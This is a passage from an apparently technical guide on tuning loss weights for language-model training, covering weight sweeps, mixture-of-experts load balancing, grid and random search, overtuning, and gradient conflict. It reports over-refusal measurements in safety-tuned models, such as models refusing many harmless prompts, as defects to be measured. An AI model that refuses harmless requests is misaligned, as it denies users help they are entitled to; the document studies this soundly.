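With a constant weight, the probe's score rose 4.5 points each time the weight doubled between 0.025 and 0.4. Raising the weight from zero to 1.6 added 20.6 points, or 165 puzzles, which is far more than noise would explain. The score for written answers rose only about 0.1 points per doubling between 0.025 and 0.4, which is indistinguishable from no change.

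Vompa and colleagues write that generated answers are best at a contrastive weight of 0.1 and get worse at higher values. That run solved 12 more puzzles than the one without the contrastive term, a difference well within the noise. It was also the best of eight runs, so its score was probably due partly to luck. Fine-tuning with only the language-modelling loss scored 76.0 on these puzzles in the sweep but 78.6 elsewhere in the paper, and this 2.6-point gap is larger than the gain at 0.1.

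The decline at high weights is more believable. The score falls by 3.1 points, or 25 puzzles, from the peak to a weight of 1.6, which is borderline by itself. But the two highest weights gave the two lowest scores, which would happen by chance one time in 28. They also scored lowest when the researchers arranged the prompt differently from training, at 62.4 and 66.6, while the six lower weights scored between 68.6 and 71.1.

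Vompa and colleagues write that the probe's accuracy rises "monotonically" with a constant weight, but their table shows it falling from 81.0 to 76.6 between weights of 0.4 and 0.8. The drop amounts to 35 puzzles, more than the choice of test questions would normally explain. Of the eight constant-weight runs, the one at 0.8 also gave the worst written answers, with either arrangement of the prompt, and the worst results on Winoground, a test of how well models combine words and images. It matched captions to images correctly in only 9.8% of cases, compared with 21.8% for the run at 1.6. The most likely explanation is that the run at 0.8 went badly, since the paper mentions that large constant weights were unstable. Repeating the run with a second seed would have settled the question.

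The sweep tested only written answers to puzzles, and by that measure a moderate contrastive weight seems to do no harm. Scores fell further on other kinds of questions, which the sweep didn't cover. On A-OKVQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about images, the original model scored 74.3. Fine-tuning on the puzzles with only the language-modelling loss lowered this to 64.7, and adding the contrastive term lowered it to 55.7. On ScienceQA, the three scores were 87.4, 79.7 and 73.8.

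The best weight also depended on the model. In an earlier search, the contrastive weight rose in equal steps to a target between 0.1 and 3.2. The best target was 0.4 for Phi and Google's Gemma 3 4B, but 1.6 for Mistral's Pixtral 12B.

### A weight that changes during training

The schedule in the last two columns starts with a relatively strong contrastive term and ends with language modelling alone. If $p$ is the share of training completed, the two weights are

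$$w_{\text{LM}} = 1-\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi p}{2}\Big), \qquad w_{\text{align}} = C\,\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi p}{2}\Big)\min(2p,\,1)$$

where $C$ is the number in the table's first column. The contrastive weight climbs for the first half of training and then falls to zero, while the language-modelling weight climbs from almost zero to 1.

At $C = 0.025$ the probe reached 81.5, compared with 62.9 for a constant weight of 0.025. Vompa and colleagues credit the schedule with "superior efficiency", but the two settings have little in common besides the number:

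| Training completed | Language-modelling weight | Contrastive weight at $C = 0.025$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With Adam or a similar optimiser, the ratio of the loss weights matters, not their absolute size. Under the schedule, this ratio stays above 0.40 for the first tenth of training. A constant weight of 0.4 scored 81.0 on the probe and 76.1 on written answers, while the schedule at $C = 0.025$ scored 81.5 and 76.9. The schedule has no clear advantage over a well-chosen constant weight on these two measures.

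The schedule does make $C$ easier to choose. Over a 32-fold range, from 0.025 to 0.8, the probe scored between 81.5 and 82.8 out of 100, except at $C = 0.2$, where it scored 83.0. Scores for the written answers showed no trend over these six runs, and their standard deviation was 1.5 points, no larger than the sampling error of a single score. At $C = 1.6$ the written-answer score fell to 68.9, about 7 points below the average of the other six, so $C$ can still be set too high even with the schedule.

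The schedule may also help with new tasks. On Winoground's caption test, the seven scheduled runs averaged 21.1% and the seven runs with a constant, non-zero weight averaged 13.8%. Individual scores on this test are unreliable, since nominally identical training gave 29.3% in the main results and 22.5% in the sweep. But six of the seven constant-weight runs scored lower than every scheduled run, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

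### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Routers tend to overuse some experts and underuse others, so developers often add a load-balancing loss that penalises uneven use.

Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, varied the weight of this loss while training OLMoE-1B-7B further on computer code. This open model has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so an even split would send each expert 12.5% of the tokens. They measure imbalance as the busiest expert's load above that even share, divided by the share. An imbalance of 4.43 therefore means that the busiest expert receives 68% of the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the language-modelling loss, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice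 test of general knowledge.

| Load-balancing weight | Imbalance | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 7.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2.29 | 8.38 | 0.41 |

The trade-off is real, although each weight again had only one seed. Across the five positive weights, each increase in the weight lowered the imbalance and raised both perplexities. The same happened when Hou and Yurtsever first trained the model on its earlier data and then switched to code. Between weights of 0.01 and 0.8, MMLU fell by 7 points in the first version and 5 in the second, well above the test's sampling error, which is under half a point with about 14,000 questions.

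To roughly estimate seed noise, the researchers trained smaller models from scratch with six seeds. The standard deviation of perplexity across seeds was 0.01 to 0.03, while perplexity on code rose by 0.08 as the weight increased from 0.01 to 0.8. Scores on the other tests changed less over that range. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, went from 0.50 to 0.51, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, went from 0.12 to 0.11, a difference of one or two problems.

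Part of the drop in performance comes from balancing the experts and part from using a loss term to do it. Hou and Yurtsever also tested a controller that adds no loss term. It adjusts a number added to each expert's score when the router chooses, so that underused experts are chosen more often. Compared with a loss weight of 0.4, the controller reached a similar imbalance (0.90 against 0.95) and the same MMLU score (0.46), but lower perplexity on both code (2.19 against 2.25) and the earlier data (7.39 against 7.60).

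Across a wider range of weights, sensitivity can be very uneven. In one series of from-scratch runs, the share of experts receiving less than a quarter of their fair load was 44.7% at a weight of 0.00001 and 43.3% at 0.0001, but 24.0% at 0.001 and 0.2% at 0.01. Testing only the two smallest weights would suggest that the weight makes no difference. Perplexity was best at 0.0001, while balance was best at 0.1, a thousand times higher.

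### When only one side is measured

In *Think Then Embed*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, Alibaba's image-and-text model, to write out its reasoning about a query and to produce a representation for search. They fixed the weight of the text loss at 1 and tried three weights on the contrastive loss. The average score on 36 search and matching tasks was 52.3 at a contrastive weight of 1, 54.7 at 10 and 56.2 at 100. A model trained with only the contrastive loss scored 58.9.

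Three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the order alone is weak evidence. The averages also don't quite match the rest of the table, where the separate scores for 20 familiar tasks and 16 new ones imply overall averages of 53.0 and 54.5 for the two higher weights. With either set of averages, the text loss appears to lower the score by several points, though the contrastive-only model also differed in how it produced its representation.

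It is surprising that a weight of 100 did not recover more of the lost performance. Cui and colleagues suspect that the gradients conflict. Another possible reason is the low temperature of 0.02, which leaves well-separated pairs with almost no gradient for the weight to multiply.

They give no scores for the quality of the written reasoning at these weights, so the sweep shows the harm from the text loss but not its benefit. They avoided the trade-off by first training the model to reason, then freezing it and training a separate head for the search representation, so they did not have to choose a loss weight between the two tasks.

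### A jagged sweep

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to label online comments as toxic or harmless. For each comment they also computed the loss on the correct label after a good written rule, such as judging a comment in context, and after a misleading rule, such as treating any mention of gender as toxic. The combined loss is

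$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_{+} - 0.1\,L_{-})$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{+}$ the loss after the good rule and $L_{-}$ the loss after the misleading one. With 646 training comments and one seed, they got these scores for macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
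| Macro F1 | 0.646 | 0.699 | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.664 | 0.733 |

These eight results have four turning points, the number expected from a random order. If the weight caused the differences, a weight of 0.4 would have to be worse than both 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.8 would have to be much worse than both 0.6 and 1.0. Noise is a simpler explanation for most of the differences.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the method has a "useful operating range" and does not depend on one carefully picked value. The second claim is fair, but the sweep can't show where the range begins or ends. Their main experiments searched only weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. These score 0.737, 0.738 and 0.733 here, so a sweep limited to them would have shown almost no change.

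Adding the term at all had a much larger effect than changing its weight. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data scored below 0.500, and even the worst weight in the sweep scored more than 0.14 higher.

### When the term itself changes little

Some results barely change even when one of the losses is removed. In *MOMATUNE*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of measurements written out as text. They combined a language-modelling loss with a matching loss that makes the hidden states of two partial copies of the same record similar. They then fine-tuned the model to predict a target, such as a property of a material, and averaged its scores over eight datasets.

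Adding the matching loss raised the average from 0.736 to 0.743. When the researchers shuffled the order of the measurements during the first stage, the average was 0.753 with or without the matching loss. Scores on individual datasets changed by up to 0.012, with five falling and three rising. The matching weight therefore hardly affects the average anywhere between zero and the value they used, unless the score rose and fell in between. They tested only one non-zero weight, so a much larger one could still do harm.

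Lyu and colleagues report that the matching loss made the model more robust to incomplete records. A developer who expects complete records could leave it out to save computation, since each training step with this loss runs the model three times instead of once.

### Trade-off, plateau or noise

A sweep shows a trade-off if one result improves and another gets worse over the same range of weights, each by more than the noise. Consistent movement over several weights, as in the load-balancing sweep, can partly make up for having only one seed. Testing more weights won't reveal a trade-off if the researchers measured only one of the competing results.

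A plateau is harder to establish, because a noisy experiment can miss a real difference. The developer first has to decide how large a difference would matter, then show that any remaining difference is smaller. Suppose the limit is 1 point, and on 10% of the test questions one model is right and the other is wrong. Even if their scores are equal, a 95% margin of error of 1 point requires about 3,800 questions, nearly five times as many as in the Phi sweep. This calculation does not include seed noise.

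Hou and Yurtsever come closer to this standard when they test the strength setting of their controller, which raises the same problem as a loss weight. With 16 or 32 experts, changing the setting over a tenfold range changed the imbalance by less than the spread between seeds. Far outside that range, the imbalance rose to its maximum of 7, so the test could clearly detect a bad setting.

If scores rise and fall erratically between neighbouring weights, running more seeds will help more than trying more weights. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two weights, a developer needs about 4 runs at each weight. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes about 16 runs at each. With only eight runs in total, doing four at each of two widely spaced weights tests whether the weight matters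 better than doing one at each of eight weights, though it would miss a peak in the middle.

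## Grid search on validation data

A weight sweep varies one loss weight at a time. Developers who have several weights to choose usually run a grid search instead. Fu and colleagues did this for KARMA but did not publish their grid. Grid search requires no theory of how the loss terms interact.

### The procedure and its cost

A typical search goes like this:

1. Fix one loss weight at 1, usually the one on the language-modelling loss. With Adam only the ratios matter, so this loses almost nothing.
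2. List values for each of the other weights, spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. Add zero, to find out whether the term helps at all.
3. Train one model for every combination.
4. Score every model on the validation data.
5. Keep the model with the best score. If one of its weights is the highest on the list, extend the list and train more models, because better values may lie beyond it.
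6. Score that model once on the test set and report the result.

The score in step 4 can be a loss or a measure of the model's behaviour, such as its refusal rate. A refusal rate can't serve as an ordinary loss term, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Grid search needs no gradient, so it can still use the refusal rate to choose the loss weights.

A grid search over five values for each of three loss weights takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 training runs. Adding a fourth weight raises this to 625, and trying three learning rates as well raises it to 1,875. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, call grid search reliable for one or two hyperparameters but find it does badly with many.

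### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

A developer can use random search instead of a grid. The developer picks a range for each loss weight, draws combinations of weights at random from those ranges, and trains as many models as the budget allows. It makes sense to draw the exponent uniformly, so that the range from 0.01 to 0.1 gets about as many runs as the range from 1 to 10. A weight of zero needs separate runs because this method never draws it.

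Random search works well because usually only a few settings matter much. Suppose the score depends on the safety weight $\beta$ and hardly at all on the contrastive weight $\gamma$. A grid with three values of each weight takes nine runs but tests only three values of $\beta$, whereas nine random runs test nine. With three weights and 125 runs, the grid tests five values of the important weight and random search tests 125. Bergstra and Bengio found that different settings mattered on different data sets, so a developer may not know in advance which weights to leave out of the search.

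With random search, the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of loss weights. If 5% of the combinations in the search range are good enough, 59 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are two weights or ten. If a run crashes, the developer can ignore it without leaving a gap in a grid.

Unlike grid search and random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the results of finished runs to choose the next one. After each run, software fits a statistical model that predicts the validation score of any untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is. The model takes little compute to fit. The software then picks the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, counting any lower score as zero improvement. Suppose the best score is 80, and the model predicts that one candidate will score 79 or 81 with equal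 probability, and another 70 or 86. The expected improvements are 0.5 and 3, so the software tries the second candidate, although its average predicted score is lower. Bayesian optimisation has to do its runs one after another or in small batches, whereas a grid or random search can do them all at once on enough machines.

Random search has had mixed results on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network. Bergstra and Bengio compared it with an expert's combination of manual and grid search on seven data sets, and it did equally well on four and better on one. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) calls random search unreliable for these networks and reports significantly better results from methods that use expected improvement.

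In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter modes for protecting a frozen Mistral 7B model. Loss weights can be searched the same way. The full grid tested each combination on 150 prompts, for a total of 7,200 responses. Optuna, a popular search program, tried 24 combinations on 30 prompts each, for a total of 720 responses, and found similarly good combinations with what Abdulkadir describes as an order of magnitude fewer evaluations. Trying fewer combinations halved the number of responses. Using fewer prompts cut it by another factor of five, but a grid search could have done that too. Rescoring the best five combinations on all 150 prompts added 750 responses. Abdulkadir didn't compare Optuna with 24 random combinations.

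### Someone has to write the score

To keep the best model, a search has to rank all of them, and two refusal rates don't give a ranking. Take two models from the same grid:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference | Difference, harmful counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 75 | 170 |
| Model B | 85% | 5% | 80 | 165 |

The difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, often called the refusal gap, favours B. Giving the harmful rate twice the weight of the harmless rate favours A, and the order changes at 1.5 times the weight. Both scores are reasonable. A developer who instead requires the model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests would also choose A.

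With grid search, developers still have to choose between safety and usefulness, but they do it when they define the score instead of when they set the loss weights. This is progress, because people can argue about a multiplier on a refusal rate more easily than about $\beta$. But a developer who says only that grid search chose the loss weights has left out the important decision, which is how the score weighs safety against usefulness.

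The refusal gap implicitly weights harmful answers against needless refusals. Suppose 1 in 100 requests to a service is harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, A answers 5 harmful ones and refuses 1,980 harmless ones, while B answers 15 harmful ones and refuses 495 harmless ones. Each harmful request is 1/100 of the harmful total, while each harmless request is only 1/9,900 of the harmless total, so one harmful answer changes the gap as much as 99 needless refusals. Some developers would agree with that weighting, but few who use the gap have chosen it deliberately.

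Abdulkadir weighted malware and jailbreak attacks at 0.4 each, and delay and flagged replies to harmless prompts at 0.1 each, and acknowledges picking these weights by hand. A worse problem is that the score may be unable to distinguish a blocked attack from a successful one. One of the filters replaced any response that a classifier rated 0.5 or higher for harm with a fixed refusal. The same classifier then rated the final responses and still classified about 90% of the jailbreak responses as harmful, probably because it was flagging refusals based on the prompts they answered. If so, a more efficient search won't help.

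### Sysformer: a search over 256 combinations

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Sysformer*, ran one of the better-documented searches over loss weights for safety. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, before the user's message. Sysformer is a small transformer that rewrites this instruction for each user message. It changes the lists of numbers that represent the instruction's tokens, while the chat model itself stays frozen. The combined loss has four terms:

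$$L = w_{\text{ref}}L_{\text{ref}} + w_{\text{compl}}L_{\text{compl}} + w_{\text{class}}L_{\text{class}} + w_{\text{recon}}L_{\text{recon}}$$

The refusal term is the language-modelling loss on a fixed refusal after a harmful request. The compliance term is the same loss on a helpful reply to a harmless request, where the reply is either a template that begins "Sure" or the chat model's own earlier answer. The classification term trains a simple head to separate harmful from harmless requests using the final hidden state, and its gradient passes back through the frozen model into Sysformer. The reconstruction term penalises changes to the system prompt to preserve the meaning of the developer's instruction.

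Sharma and colleagues fixed the refusal weight at 1 and listed these values for the rest:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Compliance weight | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 |
| Classification weight | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction weight | 0, 1 |
| Source of the helpful replies | template, the model's own |
| Extra training on ordinary instructions | yes, no |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.00001 |
| Passes through the data | 10, 20 |

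The grid has 256 combinations, and training them all for five chat models and two benchmarks would take 2,560 runs. When the compliance weight is zero, the source of the replies makes no difference, so 32 of the 256 are duplicates. The grid is also coarser than its size suggests, because for classification and reconstruction it tests only whether to include the term, not how strongly to weight it.

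Their score was the rise in refusals of harmful prompts plus the fall in refusals of harmless ones, both relative to the ordinary system prompt. A given model's refusal rates under that prompt are the same for every setting, so this score ranks the model's settings exactly as the refusal gap does.

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and 30 of each went into the test set. On those 60 prompts, with GPT-4o mini judging which replies were refusals, the chosen settings gave these refusal rates:

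| Chat model | Harmful, before | Harmless, before | Harmful, Sysformer | Harmless, Sysformer | Compliance weight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 33.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 30.0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.5 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10.0% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.3% | 13.3% | 100% | 10.0% | 0 |

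Most of these changes are large. Zephyr and Phi went from answering most harmful requests to refusing nearly all of them. Their refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 1 in 30 to 6 in 30 for Phi and from 2 to 5 for Zephyr, although Sharma and colleagues say these stayed constant. The two Llama models already refused every harmful request and mainly stopped refusing harmless ones.

Whether Sysformer improved Llama 2 depends on how the two refusal rates are weighted. With Sysformer, Llama 2 did 10 points worse on harmful requests and 63 points better on harmless ones, which the gap counts as a large improvement. If the harmful rate counts more than 6.3 times as much as the harmless one, the original model was better. The gap also counts only refusals, so the search couldn't take into account whether the replies were safe. Llama Guard, a moderation model, classified all of Llama 3.1's replies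 to the harmless prompts as safe without Sysformer, but only 83.3% (25 of 30) with it.

Zephyr, Phi and Mistral were highly sensitive to the loss weights, while Llama 3.1 barely changed. Raising the compliance weight didn't reliably reduce refusals of harmless test prompts and sometimes made results worse. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own search.

They also write that a compliance weight of 0.2 is often best. Their list of winning settings doesn't support this for Sysformer, where 0.2 won one of ten searches, 0.5 won four, 1 won three and 0 won two. For Phi, the winner was 0.2 on JailbreakBench and 1 on StrongREJECT. This may be due to real differences between the benchmarks, or to noise. Another possible cause is that their printed algorithm sums the classification loss over all prompts but divides it by the number of harmless ones. StrongREJECT has about three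 harmful prompts for each harmless one, so a classification weight of 1 is about twice as strong there as on JailbreakBench.

### Which data chose the winner

Sharma and colleagues set aside 10% of the training prompts for validation (14 prompts for JailbreakBench), but they describe using these only to decide when to stop training. They don't state which data they used for the grid search. They probably chose the best configurations on the test set, because they describe the choice where they present the test results, and their appendix lists the configurations that give "the best performance" alongside the same test figures as the main results.

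If so, the results in the table are somewhat too good. With 30 prompts of each kind and refusal rates of 90% and 10%, the refusal gap has a standard error of about 8 points. The largest gains, 50 to 63 points for Zephyr, Llama 2 and Phi, are far too big to be luck. Mistral's gap rose by 20 points, equivalent to six prompts, and some of that increase could be luck.

There is a useful check in the paper. Sharma and colleagues ran the same kind of search for a simpler method, which trains one fixed replacement for the system prompt using the same losses. Picking winners on the test set would flatter that method too, and on JailbreakBench its gap rose by only 0 to 13 points. So Sysformer's advantage is probably real, and its exact size is uncertain. (On StrongREJECT, the simpler method's figures for Llama 2 are identical to its figures for Zephyr on JailbreakBench. They include a refusal rate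 of 40%, which is impossible with 94 harmful test prompts, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.)

Using the 14 validation prompts instead would have been legitimate but almost useless, because the standard error of the gap on seven prompts of each kind is about 16 points. Two hundred prompts are too few to train a model, choose among 256 settings and test the chosen setting.

### How much the winner's score exaggerates

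Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 80%, and scores each on 100 prompts. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 points. The best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, and will go back to 80% on new prompts. The exaggeration, in points, depends on the number of settings and the number of prompts:

| Equally good settings | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,600 prompts |
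|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 125 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

These figures apply when each setting is tested on its own sample of prompts. In practice all the models answer the same prompts, so an easy set raises every score. If half the variance is shared, the 7 points fall to about 5.

Abdulkadir's grid shows how easily sampling noise can be mistaken for a real effect. The share of malware prompts that drew a harmful response ranged from 38% to 60%. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so 48 equally good settings could easily produce that range. The highest rate came from a setting that included both instructions against writing malware.

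Noise in the validation scores inflates the chosen setting's score even when all the settings are equally good, and when they differ, it can also make the search pick a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning and measure it as a share of what the search could have gained. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, and the search later finds one with 10% but replaces it with one that has a better validation score and a test error of 12%. The search has lost 2 of the 10 points it gained, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the developer would have done better to keep the first setting.

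Schneider and colleagues computed this for published searches, mostly over small models trained on tabular data. They excluded the 38.5% of searches in which no setting improved test performance more than negligibly. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, but 10% ended with a setting worse than the first one tried. Nobody has done the same for loss weights in language models, but overtuning was more common with less data, and safety benchmarks with 50 or 100 prompts are much smaller than most of the data sets in those searches.

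### Reducing the luck

The simplest remedy is a larger validation set. In the example, going from 100 prompts to 1,600 cuts the exaggeration from 7 points to 2. The models have to answer the extra prompts but need no further training. In one set of experiments that Schneider and colleagues analysed, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small data set. The developer splits the data into five parts, trains five models per setting, each time leaving out a different part, and averages the scores on the parts left out. Repeating this five times with different splits lowered the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single split. But it takes 25 training runs per setting, so a grid of 125 settings needs 3,125 runs, which few developers can manage with a language model.

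Nested validation estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search. The developer sets aside one part of the data, runs the complete search on the rest, tests the winner on the part set aside, and repeats this for the other parts. With five parts and one validation split inside each search, the 125 runs become 625. The average test score is fair because no search used the data that tested its winner. If the five searches choose different loss weights, that suggests the choice is unstable.

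Repeating every setting with several seeds also takes a lot of compute, but a developer can do it for only the best settings. Retraining the top five with three new seeds each adds 15 runs to the 125, and the average over seeds is a much better guide than a single run that may have scored well by chance.

Changing the search method helps less. Schneider and colleagues found that two Bayesian programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the effect was about a quarter smaller. Only one of the two programs found clearly better settings. According to an earlier study they cite, holding out another set of data for the final choice can make the result worse, because it leaves less data for the search.

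Bergstra and Bengio suggest reporting a test score that reflects the uncertainty about which setting is best. Suppose two settings score 84% and 82% on 100 validation prompts. Given the noise in these scores, the first setting has about a 65% chance of being better. If their test scores are 80% and 83%, the usual practice is to report 80%, because the first setting had the higher validation score. Bergstra and Bengio weight each test score by the chance that its setting is best, which gives 81%.

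A developer can also report refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests for every setting on the Pareto front. The developer then doesn't need a single score until someone has to choose a model to deploy, and readers with different priorities can choose different settings. Settings that scored well by chance are still more likely to appear on the front, so the points on it also need testing on new data.

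### Tuning on the benchmarks in the results table

A well-known benchmark is convenient validation data, but it is no longer a fair test of a model once it has been used to choose that model's settings. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a set of 2,400 training examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that sound harmful. To find good training settings, they ran all 108 combinations of six learning rates, three numbers of passes over the data and six batch sizes. The search did not include loss weights, but the same problem arises.

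They scored the 108 models on two safety benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, and also tested 60 of them for over-refusal on XSTest. They then used the best setting to compare five ways of selecting 1,200 training examples, and reported the rates of unsafe responses on six test sets. Four of the six came from SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, which they had already used to choose the setting, so those rates are probably a little too low.

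The comparison between the five methods is more reliable, because all of them used the same setting and the search had used different training data. Li and colleagues' own method also did best on the two test sets not used in the search. Its unsafe rate was 0.55% on one, compared with 1.73% for random selection, and 16.8% on the other, compared with 21.3%. However, they say they used this setting partly because it "clearly highlights the differences in the data", so it may make the differences look larger than they usually are.

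For their main results they did better, and built separate validation sets of 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They used these to choose the mix of the two kinds of training example, which works like choosing a loss weight. Of the 15 mixes they tried, three are on the Pareto front:

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.05% | 1.6% |
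| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.50% | 1.0% |

They chose the middle one, partly for its even balance. The first two differ by one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

Li and colleagues tuned the final training settings on these validation sets with their own mix of data, then used the same settings for every rival data set. The rivals might have done better with settings tuned for them, so this simple approach may be less fair than it looks. Sharma and colleagues were fairer in this respect because they ran a separate search for the simpler method.

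### When validation prompts differ from real ones

The low over-refusal rate of 1.4% on the validation set did not carry over to public benchmarks. On five of them, the model that Li and colleagues trained on the chosen mix refused 27.7% of harmless prompts on average, ranging from 10.5% to 51.9%. The final model used a higher learning rate than the models in the search, which may account for some of the difference. The main cause is probably that the harmless validation prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, and the same set of language models had rewritten both. The validation set therefore measured how well the model handled that style of prompt. Adding a thousand more prompts in the same style would have made the estimate more precise but no closer to 27.7%.

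Sysformer had a similar problem with attacks. The version trained on plain harmful requests refused them well, but when Sharma and colleagues rewrote the requests using 16 jailbreak methods, it refused about as often as the baselines. After they added examples of six of the methods to the training data, it refused nearly all the attacks on four of the five chat models, including those using the other ten methods. A search scored only on plain requests could not have measured this improvement, however many loss weights it tried. The validation set needs to include attacks too, preferably of kinds that the training data leaves out.

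## When the gradients of two terms conflict

A grid search compares finished models, so it doesn't show why one set of loss weights worked better than another. To investigate, a developer can compute the gradient of each loss term separately during training and check whether the terms push the parameters in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed that this conflict is one of the main obstacles to training one network on several tasks. Later measurements only partly support this idea.

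### Definition and threshold

To get the inner product of two gradients, multiply their entries parameter by parameter and add up the results. Two loss terms conflict if the inner product of their gradients is negative. Dividing it by the lengths of the gradients gives their cosine:

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

This is the same cosine that contrastive losses use to compare hidden states. It is 0 for gradients at right angles.

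Suppose a model has two parameters. The language-modelling gradient is $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $g_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$. Both have length 1, so their cosine equals their inner product, −0.5. A small step that follows the safety term alone would raise the language-modelling loss.

Training on the combined loss takes a step against $g_1 + \beta g_2$. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step, an approximation that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, also use to analyse safety training. With a learning rate of $\eta$, this gives

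$$\Delta L_{\text{LM}} \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \beta\, g_1\cdot g_2\big) = -\eta\,(1 - 0.5\beta)$$

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\big(g_1\cdot g_2 + \beta\,\lVert g_2\rVert^2\big) = -\eta\,(\beta - 0.5)$$

With $\beta = 1$, both losses fall, each at half the rate it would alone. The language-modelling loss rises only if $\beta$ is above 2, and the safety loss only if $\beta$ is below 0.5. Between those values, every step lowers both losses even though the gradients conflict.

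For any negative cosine $c$, the language-modelling loss rises when

$$\beta > \frac{\lVert g_1\rVert}{|c|\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

and the safety loss rises when $\beta < |c|\,\lVert g_1\rVert / \lVert g_2\rVert$. The upper limit is $1/c^2$ times the lower one. That is a factor of 4 at a cosine of −0.5 and a factor of 100 at −0.1, so a mild conflict leaves a wide range of weights that improve both losses.

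The lengths of the gradients matter as much as the angle between them:

| Length of $g_1$ | Length of $g_2$ | Cosine | Language-modelling loss rises if $\beta$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | −0.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | no value |

With a cosine of −0.1, equal weights are harmless if the gradients have the same length, but they raise the language-modelling loss if the safety gradient is 14 times as long. At a cosine of 0 there is no conflict, but the imbalance can still slow learning. If the language-modelling gradient has length 1 and the safety gradient has length 14, the combined gradient with $\beta = 1$ has a length of about 14. Capping that length at 1 makes the language-modelling loss fall at about 7% of the rate it would without the safety term. Conflict, harm and imbalance therefore need to be measured separately.

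These thresholds hold for plain gradient descent, not for Adam. If the gradients in the two-parameter example stay steady, Adam moves both parameters by $\eta$ at each step for any $\beta$ between 0 and 2, so the safety loss falls even at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Shared parameters

Two terms can conflict only in parameters that both of them train. In *ShieldHead*, the safety loss trains only the head, so it can't conflict with language modelling.

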